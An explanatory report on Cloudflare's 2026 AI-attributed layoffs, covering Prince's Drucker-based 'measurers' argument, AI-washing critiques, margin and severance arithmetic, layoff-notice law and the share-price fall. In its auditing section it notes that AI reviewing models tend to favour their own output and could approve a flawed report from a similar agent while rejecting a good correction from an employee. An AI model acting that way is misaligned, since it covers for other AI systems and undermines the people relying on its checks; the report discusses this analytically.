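Prince said he had gone back to *The Practice of Management*, a 1954 book by the management writer Peter Drucker, to understand which jobs AI would affect. He wrote that Drucker explored the roles inside a business, "which I would categorize as builders, sellers and measurers". Some reports attributed these three classes to Drucker. Prince did credit Drucker with the view that measuring mattered less than building and selling, and wrote that AI would "prove Drucker right".

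The political scientist Henry Farrell compared the op-ed with Drucker's book in Programmable Mutter's *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince* and concluded that Prince had badly misread the book. Drucker listed measurement as one of five things every manager does, along with setting objectives, organising, motivating and communicating, and developing people. He did not treat measurers as a separate class of employee, and his managers included factory foremen as well as executives. In this view, a company cannot remove the measurers and keep the managers, because they are the same people.

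Drucker and Prince also disagree about what measurement is for. Drucker wanted it to help employees direct their own work, and warned against using it to control them from above. Prince wrote that, as chief executive, he had "never had better tools to measure exactly how the business is performing", and that they helped him identify "rising stars". Farrell acknowledged that Prince also mentioned mentoring, but thought the op-ed was mostly about giving the person at the top a better view.

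Drucker expected automation to have nearly the opposite effect on management. He wrote that the new technology of the 1950s would "demand many more managers", because people freed from repetitive work would have to make more decisions. He also objected to accountants treating managers, planners and designers as overhead, since he thought they included a company's most productive people.

Some of the book supports Prince. Drucker argued that a business has only two basic functions, marketing and innovation, which is close to selling and building. But he used "marketing" to mean much more than sales, and Cloudflare had just cut its marketing department, so the argument is awkward for the company to cite. He also accepted that overhead could include expensive staff whom a company needed only because it was badly organised. A chief executive could cite that passage to justify cutting layers of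 management, but he would be admitting that the company's leaders were at fault.

Prince may have cut the right jobs even though he misread Drucker, whose forecast about managers is more than 70 years old and could be wrong about today's AI even if it was right about the machines of his own time. Farrell therefore made a separate argument, that managers use judgement to balance conflicting goals and that AI cannot reliably do this for them. For example, a company that blocks suspicious new accounts more aggressively will stop more criminals but also turn away more honest customers. A computer can find the best setting once someone has decided how many honest customers the company should be willing to lose to block one criminal, but more computing power cannot settle that question. A modern AI model can discuss the choice sensibly and recommend an answer, but someone still has to decide whether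 to accept it, and a company that no longer employs that person may accept it without noticing that there was a choice.

Farrell acknowledged that Prince and his senior staff may have considered all this properly and written a sloppy op-ed. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing which managers left and what work they did.

### When managers run the system that checks them

Farrell retells a story from Drucker's book about a company whose control department audited every manager's unit and sent the results only to the president, who then confronted the managers. The managers came to hate the department, and more and more of them ran their units to look good in the audits rather than to do good work. Continuous AI auditing could make this worse if it worked the same way, since employees would be trying to satisfy the measurements every day instead of once a quarter.

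In the story, auditors had too much power over managers below the president. Replacing auditors with software could also leave too little check on the people at the top. At most large listed companies, internal auditors can take their findings to the board of directors as well as to management. An auditor who discovers that an executive has recorded a sale too early can refuse to approve it, tell the board, or resign and explain why. An AI system may be more likely to discover the problem because it can read every contract, and it has no career for the executive to threaten. But executives would control the check on their own work if they chose which risks the system looks for, how serious a problem must be before it raises an alert, and who receives the alerts.

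Prince told investors in May that AI reviewers gave every code change a "tireless and uncorrelated set of eyes". By "uncorrelated" he presumably meant that the reviewer makes different mistakes from whoever did the work, which is the main reason for having a second person check anything. That is a fair description of an AI model reviewing code that a human wrote. It is less convincing when another AI model did the original work, as agents increasingly do at Cloudflare, because similar models may miss the same errors. AI models that judge work also tend to favour their own output, so an agent could approve a flawed report by a similar agent and reject a good correction from an employee.

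A company can guard against much of this without giving up the AI. It can put the system under auditors who report to the board, keep records that executives cannot alter, and test whether the system finds planted false invoices. Cloudflare already logs its agents' calls to AI models, which gives auditors a fuller record than a colleague's notes would. But these safeguards all need people who understand both the business and the system and are free to criticise either, and Prince classed internal auditors among the measurers.

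Mistakes at Cloudflare can also affect many people outside the company. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare layoffs test investor faith in AI-led productivity* noted that Spotify, Uber, X and ChatGPT depend on Cloudflare's network and that past outages had taken down large parts of the web. It asked what oversight and backup would remain if the AI systems failed. A wrong entry in the marketing accounts would do little harm, but a missed fault in the procedures that protect the network could take customers offline before anyone at Cloudflare had looked at the alert.

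## The sceptics' explanation: past hiring, margins and AI costs

Critics accused Cloudflare of AI washing, or blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. This suspicion was already common. The morning after the announcement, the Reuters report *Cloudflare's slowing growth disappoints investors betting on AI boost* (Varghese, 2026) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those warning that companies were using AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway.

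The stronger version of the charge is that AI had nothing to do with the cuts. The weaker version is that AI did make some employees more productive, but Cloudflare had other reasons to shrink its payroll and talked about AI because it was the most flattering reason. This weaker charge could be true even if the company's agents worked as well as it claimed. The Decoder, which put together the fullest case against Cloudflare, came close to the weaker version. It concluded that the cuts looked "a lot like AI washing", but allowed that Prince may have been counting on real efficiency gains.

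### Past hiring

The simplest alternative explanation is that Cloudflare had hired too many people. Its workforce grew 40% in two years, from 3,682 employees at the end of 2023 to 5,156 at the end of 2025. Cloudflare wrote in its annual report that growth had put "a significant strain on our management" and on its administrative, operational and financial systems. The Decoder took this as a hint that the company had overhired.

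Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more general version of the argument in a podcast interview that Angelo quoted. He said that essentially every large company was overstaffed, many of them by 75%, and that they now had "the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI". This would explain why an overstaffed company might wait until 2026 to cut jobs, because dismissing a fifth of the staff normally means admitting that managers hired badly, whereas now managers can cite AI and present the cuts as foresight.

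The trouble with applying this to Cloudflare is that its revenue grew much faster than its staff:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,296.7 million | $1,669.6 million | $2,167.9 million | +67% |
| Employees at year end | 3,682 | 4,263 | 5,156 | +40% |
| Revenue per employee | $352,000 | $392,000 | $420,000 | +19% |

If Cloudflare had kept revenue per employee at its 2023 level, it would have had about 6,150 employees at the end of 2025, roughly 1,000 more than it did. This weakens the overhiring argument without refuting it. Cloudflare may already have had too many people in 2023, after its workforce nearly tripled in four years. Software companies also expect revenue to grow faster than staff, because they can sell the same program to another customer without writing it again.

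The "strain" sentence is weak evidence too. It comes from the risk factors, where companies list what might go wrong, and it refers to growth in customers and traffic as well as in staff. Strained administrative systems don't clearly show that a company has too many administrators. It may instead have hired faster than its managers could train people. In the same report, filed ten weeks before the cuts, Cloudflare said it expected to keep hiring.

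The sceptics have a better case on administrative spending. According to edgar.tools, a website that tabulates company filings, Cloudflare's general and administrative expenses grew 78%, from $218 million in 2023 to $389 million in 2025. Sales and marketing grew 54% over the same period, and research and development grew 43%. Administration was the only one of the three to grow faster than revenue, and it includes the finance and legal staff whom Prince called measurers. He may therefore have been right about where Cloudflare had surplus staff, even if AI did not create the surplus.

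The excess was small, though. If administrative expenses had grown in line with revenue, they would have been about $365 million in 2025, roughly $25 million less than they were. That difference would pay for a couple of hundred employees at most, not 1,100. Some of it went to stock pay and outside bills, and the figure surely leaves out some administrators in other departments.

Prince replied that Cloudflare was not correcting a mistake. "Just because you're fit doesn't mean you can't get fitter", he told investors on Cloudflare's call, describing the company as the fittest it had ever been. He later wrote that it had a record number of open positions. A company that simply had too many employees would not be advertising for more, but one with too many in finance and marketing and too few in sales might. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether those finance and marketing jobs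 were unnecessary all along or became unnecessary when the agents arrived, and headcount figures cannot settle it.

### Falling margins

Second, The Decoder argued that Cloudflare was losing money and keeping less of each dollar of revenue. The company made a GAAP operating loss of $62.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, and its GAAP gross margin had fallen from 75.9% to 71.2% in a year. The adjusted margin, 72.8%, was a record low, according to Varghese.

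Cloudflare had lost money every year and kept hiring, so the loss alone explains little. The fall in gross margin was new. In 2024, the direct cost of delivering the service grew more slowly than revenue, but in 2025 it grew by 46% while revenue grew by 30%. Converge Digest reported that the GAAP gross margin had already fallen to 73.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, from 76.4% a year earlier, and attributed this to investment in the network. By the time Cloudflare's leaders were planning the cuts, they had seen the margin shrink for at least two quarters.

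Seifert answered that much of the latest fall came from accounting. Cloudflare handles traffic for free and paying users on the same servers. It books the cost of paid traffic as a cost of revenue, but books the cost of free traffic as a marketing expense, because free users provide data for its security products and sometimes become customers. When a free user starts paying, the cost of that user's traffic moves from marketing to cost of revenue. Gross margin counts only cost of revenue, so it falls even though the company is spending no more than before.

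Suppose a company has annual revenue of $100 million and spends $22 million a year serving paying customers and $8 million serving free ones, which it counts as a marketing expense. Its gross margin is 78%. Then some of the free users, whose traffic costs $3 million a year, start paying $1 million a year between them. Revenue rises to $101 million and the cost of revenue to $25 million, so the gross margin drops to about 75%. But the marketing expense falls by $3 million, and the company is $1 million a year better off.

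Prince told investors that this was happening because many of Cloudflare's free users were software developers, who had begun paying for its developer tools. The explanation predates the job cuts. StatementDog's *Cloudflare Inc (NET) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the February investor call, lists paid traffic and the allocation of network costs as the main reasons for the previous quarter's fall.

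Cloudflare did not disclose how much cost had moved, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If costs moved out of marketing, sales and marketing expenses should have fallen as a share of revenue, and they did fall, from 38% to 36% on the adjusted figures, or by between two and three points allowing for rounding. If the shift caused that whole decline, it would account for about half to two-thirds of the 4.3-point fall in adjusted gross margin. The true share could be higher, because Cloudflare was also hiring salespeople, whose pay would have offset part of the decline. It could be lower if the company had become more economical in its marketing.

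The rest of the fall in gross margin was probably real. Seifert said that Cloudflare's fast-growing developer products had a lower gross margin than its other products, and that the company's gross margin "may continue to trend down in the near term". He argued that operating margin was becoming the better measure because it also includes the cost of winning customers, which is low for developers. Adjusted operating margin fell only slightly, from 11.7% to 11.4%.

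A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that falling gross margin gave Cloudflare a motive to cut jobs. The operating margin held up because the company's other expenses (sales, research and administration) fell from 65.4% of revenue to 61.4%. If gross margin keeps falling, that share must keep falling too for the operating margin to hold, and a large part of those expenses is pay. However, a company growing at 30% a year can reduce that share without dismissing anybody. If Cloudflare had held its payroll flat for a year, pay would have fallen by almost a quarter as a share of revenue. Shrinking margins are therefore a good reason to hire more slowly, but they don't explain cutting a fifth of the staff at once unless Cloudflare's leaders wanted higher profits quickly.

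### Salaries in exchange for servers and AI

Malik Ahmed Khan, an equity analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Reuters that Cloudflare was "trading higher infrastructure costs and depreciation for salaries" to keep its profits up. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the price of a server over the years a company uses it. In Khan's account, Cloudflare was spending less on staff to offset higher spending on its network.

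If he was right, AI did cause the job cuts, but for a different reason than Prince gave. Cloudflare would have cut the jobs because AI was expensive to provide, whether or not agents could do the employees' work.

Cloudflare's spending plans fit this account. It forecast that it would spend 14% to 15% of its 2026 revenue on network equipment, which comes to between $390 million and $420 million. It spent about $58 million of that in the first quarter, so it would have to spend at about twice that rate for the rest of the year. If a server lasts five years, each year's purchases at this level add about $80 million to annual costs. But Cloudflare expects the services it runs on these servers to bring in revenue, and it had enough cash to afford them without saving on salaries. Khan's point was about reported profit, though, and cutting salaries to offset the added equipment costs makes sense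 on that measure.

Adam Borg of Stifel had asked on the investor call about a different cost, the coding agents that Cloudflare's own engineers run. He asked how the company weighed the agents' benefits against their price and, apparently, how much of the job cuts was meant to pay for them.

Prince conceded that costs had risen as usage grew, but said they had not risen "nearly as much as some others". He said Cloudflare got good prices partly because most of the big AI companies were its customers. He added that it could run many models on its own machines, and that most of its use of coding tools never left its network. Employees reach the models through a gateway, which he said could send simple tasks to Cloudflare's own hardware, at "essentially no marginal cost", and keep the more expensive outside models for important work.

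Sorting requests this way is a sensible way to save money. Many office tasks, such as summarising a document, do not need the best model available, and using an idle chip adds almost no cost beyond electricity. But the saving depends on having idle chips, and Prince also told investors that Cloudflare was bringing the utilisation of its AI chips closer to the 70% to 80% of its ordinary processors. The busier the AI chips are with customers' work, the sooner heavy use by employees means buying more of them. That cost is then recorded under infrastructure and depreciation, where Khan said it was rising.

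Prince gave no dollar amount and did not say whether the cuts were partly meant to offset the cost of AI. He seems to have been right that the company could control that cost. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), an October blog post, describes how engineers responded when the cost of each run of the company's AI code reviewer doubled. They examined the reviewer's token use and cut the bill by 68%, partly by sending work to cheaper models and partly through prompt caching, which avoids paying full price each time a model rereads the same text. If the 68% is measured from the doubled cost, a review ended up about a third cheaper than before the increase. The episode supports Borg's suspicion that these costs can climb quickly, but it also shows that a company can reduce them without dismissing anyone.

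Shih (2026), an outside analyst, disagreed with Khan and wrote in *Cloudflare reports 1Q26 results* that the cut was more about the shift to AI than about saving money.

### How much the cuts would save

Cloudflare has not published the yearly saving, but it can be estimated from the severance terms. The Stack's *Cloudflare cuts 1100 jobs, cites 600% increase in AI use* (2026) reported that Cloudflare expected the cash part of the restructuring charge to be $105 million to $110 million, and that severance equalled full base pay until the end of 2026. If that cash covers the laid-off employees' pay for the 238 days from 7 May to 31 December, their pay for a full year would be between $161 million and $169 million, or about $150,000 a person.

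So the estimate is roughly $160 million to $170 million a year before stock pay. It rests on several assumptions:

- **The cash is nearly all pay and benefits for those months.** Some of it may be for legal fees or for longer notice periods abroad, in which case the yearly saving is smaller.
- **Severance matches what these employees cost.** Base pay leaves out bonuses, and an employee also needs software and perhaps a desk, so the saving could be larger.
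- **Cloudflare does not replace them.** In fact it planned to hire more salespeople, so the figure is the saving from these 1,100 jobs, not the fall in the company's total payroll.

Stock pay would add to the saving under standard accounting rules. It cost about $510 million a year, including payroll taxes, or $93,000 per employee. If those who left received an average amount, the cuts saved about another $100 million. They probably received less than average, since technology companies tend to give the most stock to engineers and executives.

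The estimated saving is about 40% of the $418 million to $421 million non-GAAP operating profit that Cloudflare had forecast for 2026. It is also nearly 6% of the year's expected revenue, so if the company kept all of it, its operating margin would rise by almost six percentage points. Whatever the motive for the cuts, Cloudflare very probably calculated the saving beforehand.

The estimate also shows that Khan's explanation is at least arithmetically possible. On revenue of $2.8 billion, a 4.3-point fall in gross margin costs about $120 million a year, or less without the accounting shift, and the salary saving would more than cover that.

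Borg's explanation looks less likely to account for the whole cut. To use up $165 million a year, Cloudflare would have to spend about $37,500 more a year on AI tools for each of the 4,400 employees who remained. Spending might rise that much for an engineer who runs agents all day, but an average increase that large is much less likely, because only about 60% of employees were using the company's AI coding tools in the spring and much of the work ran on Cloudflare's own machines.

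In Cloudflare's guidance of 7 May, planned costs for 2026 fell by far less than the departing employees' pay. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' case, that the company cut jobs just to report a higher profit that year. It does not rule out that Cloudflare moved money from salaries to infrastructure, because Seifert did not say how much of the difference would go to new salespeople and how much to other things.

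### The comparison with Block

Sceptics often mentioned Block, the financial technology company behind Square and Cash App. In late February 2026, Block announced that it was cutting over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Like Prince, he was running a growing business and said that AI had changed how it should work.

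Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired during the pandemic, but not that this was the whole explanation. The Decoder's article on Cloudflare omits that distinction, saying he "later admitted Block had simply overhired during Covid". The day after the announcement, he told critics on X that Block had overhired because he had wrongly built separate company structures for Square and Cash App. In the fuller version of the post that ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle quoted, he added "which we corrected mid-2024" and said the criticism "misses all the complexity" Block had taken on through lending, banking and instalment payments. Fortune (2026) also reported him saying that the company had dealt with the overhiring two years earlier.

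Some critics left out the correction. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, ended his quotation before it and concluded that Dorsey was admitting a structural mistake while calling the repair an AI transformation. Futurism's *That's Jacked Up* also used the admission as evidence that AI was a convenient excuse.

They may still have been right about Block. The Decoder had reported that Block's workforce grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022. In November 2023 the company set a limit of 12,000 employees, and during 2024 it stayed below this partly by merging teams that did the same work. Sceptics can argue from this that Block was cutting staff for ordinary reasons long before it mentioned AI, while Dorsey can argue that it had already fixed its overhiring. By February 2026, Block had about a fifth fewer employees than at its peak, so it had corrected at least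 some of the overhiring.

The comparison fits Cloudflare poorly. Block's workforce more than tripled in three years and then shrank, whereas Cloudflare's grew by 40% in two years, well after the pandemic, while its revenue grew by 67%. Prince has made no admission like Dorsey's. Block's case does show that a chief executive can sincerely believe in AI while also correcting his own earlier decisions, and that he is likely to cite AI rather than those decisions in the letter to shareholders.

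### What the Challenger count records

News reports about Cloudflare often included a national total of AI-related job cuts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. Angelo cited its figure of 49,135 AI-related cuts for 2026 to that point. By the end of November the total had reached 142,393, up 160% on the same period of 2025, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

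These are the reasons employers give in their announcements. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out that the count does not independently measure what caused each cut. To measure that, the firm would have to know how the work was done before and after, which most employers do not publish. The count could be too high if companies credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low if they replace people with AI and blame the economy.

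The number of cuts attributed to AI seems to depend heavily on which employers are announcing cuts and what they announce. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, a rise too large to be explained by one month's improvement in AI's ability to replace people. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Such plans can take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

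The wider figures do not show AI causing a general wave of layoffs. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier, mostly because cuts fell steeply in sectors such as government, retail and warehousing (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Technology companies were a partial exception, announcing 178,450 cuts, 16% more than the year before, though this total includes cuts for every reason.

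This is little evidence about Cloudflare itself. AI could have displaced its finance staff even if it was displacing few people elsewhere, and a rising national count of job cuts attributed to AI would not confirm Prince's explanation. If that count includes Cloudflare's 1,100 jobs, it is because the company gave AI as the reason.

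## How the cuts reached employees and how they responded

Prince and Zatlyn sent two emails on 7 May. Cloudflare's employees learned from the second, not from their managers, whether they still had a job.

### Two emails from the founders

Prince and Zatlyn said they felt that the message about the cuts should come only from them, because Prince had personally sent every job offer in the company's history. They called the cuts "a moment we need to own".

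Emailing everyone at once is quick and spares people days of watching colleagues being called into meetings. At least some of the individual emails seem to have arrived well within the promised hour. In *Cloudflare to cut about 20% workforce*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a systems engineer wrote "Looks like I'm affected" apparently at 1:46 pm Pacific time, about half an hour after the founders' blog post. Because copies also went to personal addresses, the news would reach people who could no longer open their work accounts.

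Employees cannot ask questions of an email, and managers who have no part in the process cannot point out mistakes. In *Great colleagues but poor handling of layoffs* (2026), a review dated 16 May on Glassdoor, where staff rate their employers, an anonymous senior software engineer alleged that Cloudflare had made such mistakes. The engineer wrote that the company had laid off some people by "accident" and already offered them their jobs back, and that others had lost their jobs while on call, responsible for responding if something broke. Nobody has confirmed either allegation.

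An earlier Cloudflare dismissal had already become public in January 2024, when Brittany Pietsch, an account executive, filmed her dismissal call and posted a nine-minute video on TikTok. She had received a calendar invitation for a 15-minute call with two human resources representatives whom she said she did not know. According to Fortune (2024), she still did not know afterwards whether Cloudflare had made her redundant or fired her. Emily Rella reported in Entrepreneur that Prince's reply on X drew 4.1 million views.

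The founders did not mention that episode in 2026, but their email addressed part of what had gone wrong. It came from people everyone knew, who said the cuts did not reflect anyone's performance. It did not give employees the conversation Pietsch had sought, in which someone who knew her work would explain the decision.

No known account describes what the founders told staff at the all-hands meeting they had promised, or what staff asked.

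### What the severance package was worth

Departing employees received the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of 2026, and Cloudflare promised to continue healthcare support for those in the United States until then. Shares due to vest by 15 August would still vest. Cloudflare also waived the usual one-year wait before new employees' shares begin to vest, and gave them part of their grant in proportion to their time at the company, counted up to August.

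Take an invented employee in San Francisco who earns $150,000 a year, close to the average that Cloudflare's severance costs imply. She has a grant of 1,600 shares that vest over four years, 100 every quarter, and half of them have already vested. The next two instalments are due on 15 May and 15 August. The shares traded at about $209 on the evening of the announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times report reprinted as GovTech's *Cloudflare Cites AI as Basis for Significant Workforce Cuts*. At that price, she gets:

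| | Calculation | Value before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay, 8 May to 31 December | 238/365 of $150,000 | $97,800 |
| Two instalments of shares | 200 × $209 | $41,800 |
| Total | | $139,600 |

She also gets the healthcare support, but the founders did not put a value on it. Her shares are worth slightly more than the average of $32,000 to $36,000 a person that Cloudflare expected the vesting to cost. The total is close to what the company ended up paying per person. SiliconANGLE reported a charge of $150.7 million, which comes to $137,000 for each of the 1,100 people.

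Her August shares turned out to be worth more than they had been in May. *Cloudflare Q2 Earnings Beat Expectations as AI Growth Meets Workforce Cuts* (McCann, 2026) gives the share price as $330.51 before the market opened on 7 August. If that price held for another week, her second instalment was worth about $33,100 instead of $20,900, and the whole package was worth nearly $152,000.

But she also loses the 600 shares that would have vested after August. At $209 they are worth $125,400, more than her severance pay. She would have had to work until early 2028 to receive them all, so this is lost future pay rather than money Cloudflare owed her. Still, for an employee who counts shares as part of her pay, "full base pay" replaces only part of it. The package excludes even the next instalment, due in November, although her salary continues until the end of December.

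The waiver of the one-year minimum made a big difference to recent hires. Someone who joined on 1 November 2025 with the same grant would ordinarily have left with no shares. Under the waiver, with time counted up to 15 August, that person would receive about 315 shares, worth about $66,000 at the May price.

### Whether it led the industry

The founders wrote that their severance packages "lead the industry", but they did not name the companies they were comparing themselves with or give any other company's terms. Several other companies could have served as comparisons. Coinbase had announced a 14% cut two days earlier, PayPal was reportedly planning to cut 20%, and Meta, Block and Oracle had all announced layoffs that year, according to GovTech.

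Every departing employee received pay from 8 May to the end of the year, or 34 weeks, regardless of how long they had worked at Cloudflare. Many companies pay a basic number of weeks plus extra for each year of service. Under a formula of 16 weeks plus two for each year, which is invented but not unusual, an employee would need nine years' service to receive as much. Few Cloudflare employees had been there that long. The company had only 1,270 employees at the end of 2019, so at least three-quarters of the roughly 5,500 it had before the cuts must have joined after that.

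By that standard the pay was generous, especially for newer staff. The share terms were less impressive, because a competitor that let shares vest until the end of the year could beat Cloudflare's offer for anyone with a large grant. The claim to lead the industry is therefore plausible for pay but unproven for the whole package.

Even people who disliked the announcement tended to like the severance package. One Hacker News commenter called the announcement "pretty heartless" but the package "very, very nice". Another, who had lost a job elsewhere, wrote that many people at other companies had received no severance or early vesting.

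### What employees said

The public evidence of what employees thought is mostly a few posts by people using pseudonyms, and outsiders cannot confirm that they worked at Cloudflare. Departing employees might have kept quiet to protect their severance, and remaining employees to avoid annoying their employer. The posts show that some people held these views, but not how common the views were.

A Hacker News poster who claimed to be an engineering manager leaving a job they loved wrote, "I refuse to believe it was about AI." The poster said that in their experience "the bottleneck was never code", that their team had so much to do that they had been trying to hire, and that the people losing their jobs were the ones who "make things run".

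Prince might well accept much of that description. He said the cuts fell heavily on middle managers and on people who supported the programmers. He and the manager disagree about whether the company could do without that work. Research by Demirer and colleagues on bottlenecks after coding offers the manager's view some support. But someone who runs one busy team cannot tell whether the whole company has too many people. Prince could also answer that agents would soon take over the coordination too.

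Posters also disputed how many engineers had lost their jobs. According to one commenter, Prince had claimed on X that Cloudflare laid off very few software engineers, but the commenter knew of "at least an entire team" that had been laid off. Both could be right, because a small percentage of the engineers could still include whole teams. If Cloudflare had about 1,300 engineers, as BNP Paribas estimated, laying off 5% of them would affect 65 people, or about eight teams of eight.

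The Glassdoor reviewer's account is much harder to reconcile with Prince's. The reviewer said the cuts heavily hit "many (if not most)" software teams, which were already badly understaffed. The reviewer was angry and may be generalising from nearby teams, but Prince, as chief executive, has an obvious interest in making the number of engineers laid off sound small. Cloudflare could settle the question by publishing that number.

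The reviewer also argued that pushing staff to let AI write their code made no sense at a security company, and blamed more frequent outages on the current chief technology officer's tenure. On Hacker News, a commenter who had spoken privately to Cloudflare engineers in the months before the cuts described similar pressure to release new products even if quality suffered. These complaints seem to conflict with Prince's claim in June that incidents had fallen sharply, but neither he nor his critics gave figures, and they may have been describing different months.

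An anonymous reviewer on the same Glassdoor page was more favorable, giving Cloudflare four stars out of five the day after the announcement. The reviewer complained of stress and pressure to release new features but did not mention the layoffs.

Many outsiders in the Hacker News discussion noticed awkward similarities between the cuts and Cloudflare's September 2025 announcement that it would hire 1,111 interns in 2026 to "help build the future". The company cut about the same number of employees, and its post about the cuts was called *Building for the future* and ended with a link to the intern announcement. One commenter predicted that fewer interns would want to return as permanent staff, and that those who did would worry about being cut next. IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era* pointed out that the founders' stated wish not to repeat the cuts was not a guarantee.

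### Being called a measurer

On the day of the cuts, Prince seemed keen to help laid-off employees find new jobs. When the technology entrepreneur Mikael Pawlo suggested a web page listing them, with links to their LinkedIn profiles, Prince replied, "That's the plan."

In their email, the founders praised departing employees for their "unique set of skills" and predicted that they would find other great places to work. They did not use the word "measurers," which he applied to most of those employees in his Wall Street Journal piece less than two weeks later.

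The best-known criticism of the label came from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya. On the *All-In* podcast, he told Prince, in effect, that he had done "a horrible job", and compared the label to a "scarlet letter", as Stocktwits' *Chamath Palihapitiya Rips Into Cloudflare CEO's Layoff Memo* reported. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *'Shut The F*** Up'*, he complained that the word lacked empathy and placed an unnecessary burden on people who had just lost their jobs.

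He had a point about job hunting. A recruiter who sees that someone left Cloudflare in May 2026 may now assume that the person did work a machine can do. Recruiters may assume the same of the programmers and salespeople who left, because Cloudflare has not published which roles it cut. In his newspaper column, Prince was writing about types of job rather than individuals, but that distinction may not help an accountant whose next employer has read only the headline.

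Little is known about how the former employees felt about the word. The Hacker News discussion and the Glassdoor review both came before the column.

### Layoff notices, consultation and legal claims

Federal and California law require large companies to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, according to Courthouse News' 2022 article *Elon Musk's Twitter sued over massive layoff plan*. By LayoffTracker's dates, Cloudflare filed its notice for the 224 people in San Francisco eight days before their layoffs took effect. A 60-day notice period would have run until 6 July.

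This does not establish that Cloudflare broke the law. Employees who get too little warning can generally claim pay and benefits for the missing days, so employers often pay staff for the full period instead of keeping them at work. Cloudflare's severance covered those 60 days almost four times over. However, a payment that employees receive only if they sign away their right to sue may not count towards what the law requires. The founders' email did not mention any such condition.

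California is the only state where LayoffTracker lists a notice from Cloudflare. Almost 900 of the people who lost their jobs were not covered by it, but nearly half of Cloudflare's staff worked abroad. If the cuts were spread evenly, the San Francisco notice did not cover about 350 people in the United States who lost their jobs. Federal law generally requires notice only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so cuts at small offices may not have required one. The tracker could also have missed some notices.

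A second tracker, LayoffCheck's *Cloudflare Layoffs*, lists about 1,364 people in three rounds since January 2024. The 1,100 cuts announced in May and the 224 in the San Francisco notice account for all but 40 of these, so the total is probably too high because it includes the San Francisco employees twice. The other 40 would belong to the round in which Pietsch lost her job.

European Union law requires employers considering collective redundancies to consult employees' representatives while the outcome can still change. Britain has similar rules, and an employer proposing 100 or more redundancies at one establishment must begin consultation at least 45 days before the first dismissal. Yet the founders told staff everywhere by email that "we've made the decision", and referred to "those departing today". For employees in these countries, the email may have marked the start of a legal process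 rather than the end of their employment.

Cloudflare's timetable ran to the end of September, which left time for consultations. Cloudflare did not describe any in the filing that set out the timetable, and their course and outcome are not publicly documented.

Shareholders sued Cloudflare in July over changes to its share structure, not over the job cuts, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

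## How investors reacted

Cloudflare's shares closed at a record high on 7 May, about 15 minutes before the company announced the cuts. StatMuse, a market data website, gives the closing price as $256.79. *Cloudflare Just Hit the AI-First Reset Button* (Moadel, 2026) gives the next day's close as $196.13. The shares therefore fell 23.6% between the two closes.

MarketBeat (2026) put Cloudflare's market value at $68.86 billion on 8 May. At the closing price, that implies about 351 million shares. Those shares were worth about $90 billion the day before, so shareholders lost roughly $21 billion.

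### Why reports of the fall differ

Most of the smaller falls reported in the press are from after-hours trading, which takes place electronically once the exchange has closed. Prices move easily then because far fewer shares change hands. StockStory (2026) reported that the shares fell 12% to $223.96 immediately after the results, although the fall from the closing price was nearly 13%. By 6:49 pm in New York, SiliconANGLE was reporting a fall of more than 16%. *NET Stock Tanks After Axing 1,100 Employees Amid AI Push* (Nayar, 2026) reported a fall of nearly 18% at 7:38 pm, and Quartz gave 18% to 19% for the evening.

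These figures were all reasonable when reporters wrote them, but some stayed in use after that evening. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare cuts 20% of its jobs due to AI* described the 19% as a drop "in one day alone". Three months later, SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare shares jump 18% on revenue beat and raised full-year outlook* (2026) still said that the shares had fallen more than 16% after the first-quarter results. The Next Web's *Cloudflare beat earnings, cut 1,100 jobs* (2026) gave the correct size of the fall, 24%, but placed the results on Wednesday instead of Thursday and the fall on Thursday instead of Friday.

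### What else investors learned that afternoon

The results release included the job cuts, the second-quarter forecast and the lower gross margin, so even the first 12% fall in the share price was a reaction to all three. The later falls are no easier to attribute to a single cause, because on the investor call Prince defended the cuts while Seifert warned that gross margin might keep falling and that spending on the network would rise.

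Cloudflare forecast second-quarter revenue of $664 million to $665 million, with a midpoint at most about 0.2% below the consensus. CNBC's *Cloudflare stock sinks 24% after earnings as company cuts 1,100 employees* put the consensus at $665 million, and SiliconANGLE's report put it at about $666 million. However, SiliconANGLE noted that investors had expected the company to raise its guidance after such a good first quarter.

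Cloudflare raised its full-year revenue forecast above the consensus of about $2.79 billion. But the midpoint rose by only $19 million, and first-quarter revenue had already beaten analysts' expectations by $18 million, so the increase added almost nothing for the rest of the year. Subtracting first-quarter revenue and the second-quarter forecast from the full-year forecast leaves about $1,505 million for the second half, 28% more than the $1,177 million that Google Finance shows for the second half of 2025. Investors who took the forecast literally would have expected growth to slow from 34% in the first quarter to 30% in the second and 28% in the second half.

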